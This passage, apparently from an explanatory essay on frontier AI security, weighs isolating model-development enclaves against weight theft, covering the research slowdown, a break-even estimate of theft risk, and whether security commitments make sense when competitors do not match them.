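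It could also rewrite exposed software. RAND thought that popular machine-learning programs would fail a strict review because they rely on so much outside code, and that replacing them would take a very significant effort. Models now do this kind of work well. Gekker and colleagues rank AI that writes more secure code fifth among their priorities, and *formal verification* ninth. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or chip design can never do a certain thing, such as send out more than a set amount of data. The proof applies to the design and its assumptions, so it would not reveal tampering with the chip itself.

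The developer should do this work away from any network the intruder may be reading. An AI lead also does little to speed up constructing a building or vetting staff, and chipmakers need years to add new security functions.

Isolation makes research slower. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding inside the enclaves, so a researcher who can now try a change in minutes would have to wait for it to be tested and signed. RAND noted that many current tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings need full access to the weights. The Thiergart draft would also forbid network connections between enclaves at different sites. Large amounts of data would have to be moved on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres.

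As a hypothetical example, if isolation slows research by 10%, a developer loses about five weeks of progress a year. If an intruder steals its best model, the developer loses its whole lead, say 200 days. Measured only in days of lead, isolation that reliably prevents theft is worthwhile if the yearly chance of theft without isolation is above about 18%. If isolation prevents only half of thefts, that chance has to be above about 37%.

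If only one developer isolates its models, it also loses ground to its competitors. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now argues that some of its earlier commitments, including one on RAND-level security, make sense only if other companies match them. This argument has some merit when the concern is commercial rivals. It is weaker when a state is already inside the developer's systems, because moving faster without protecting the weights also gives that state a better model to steal.
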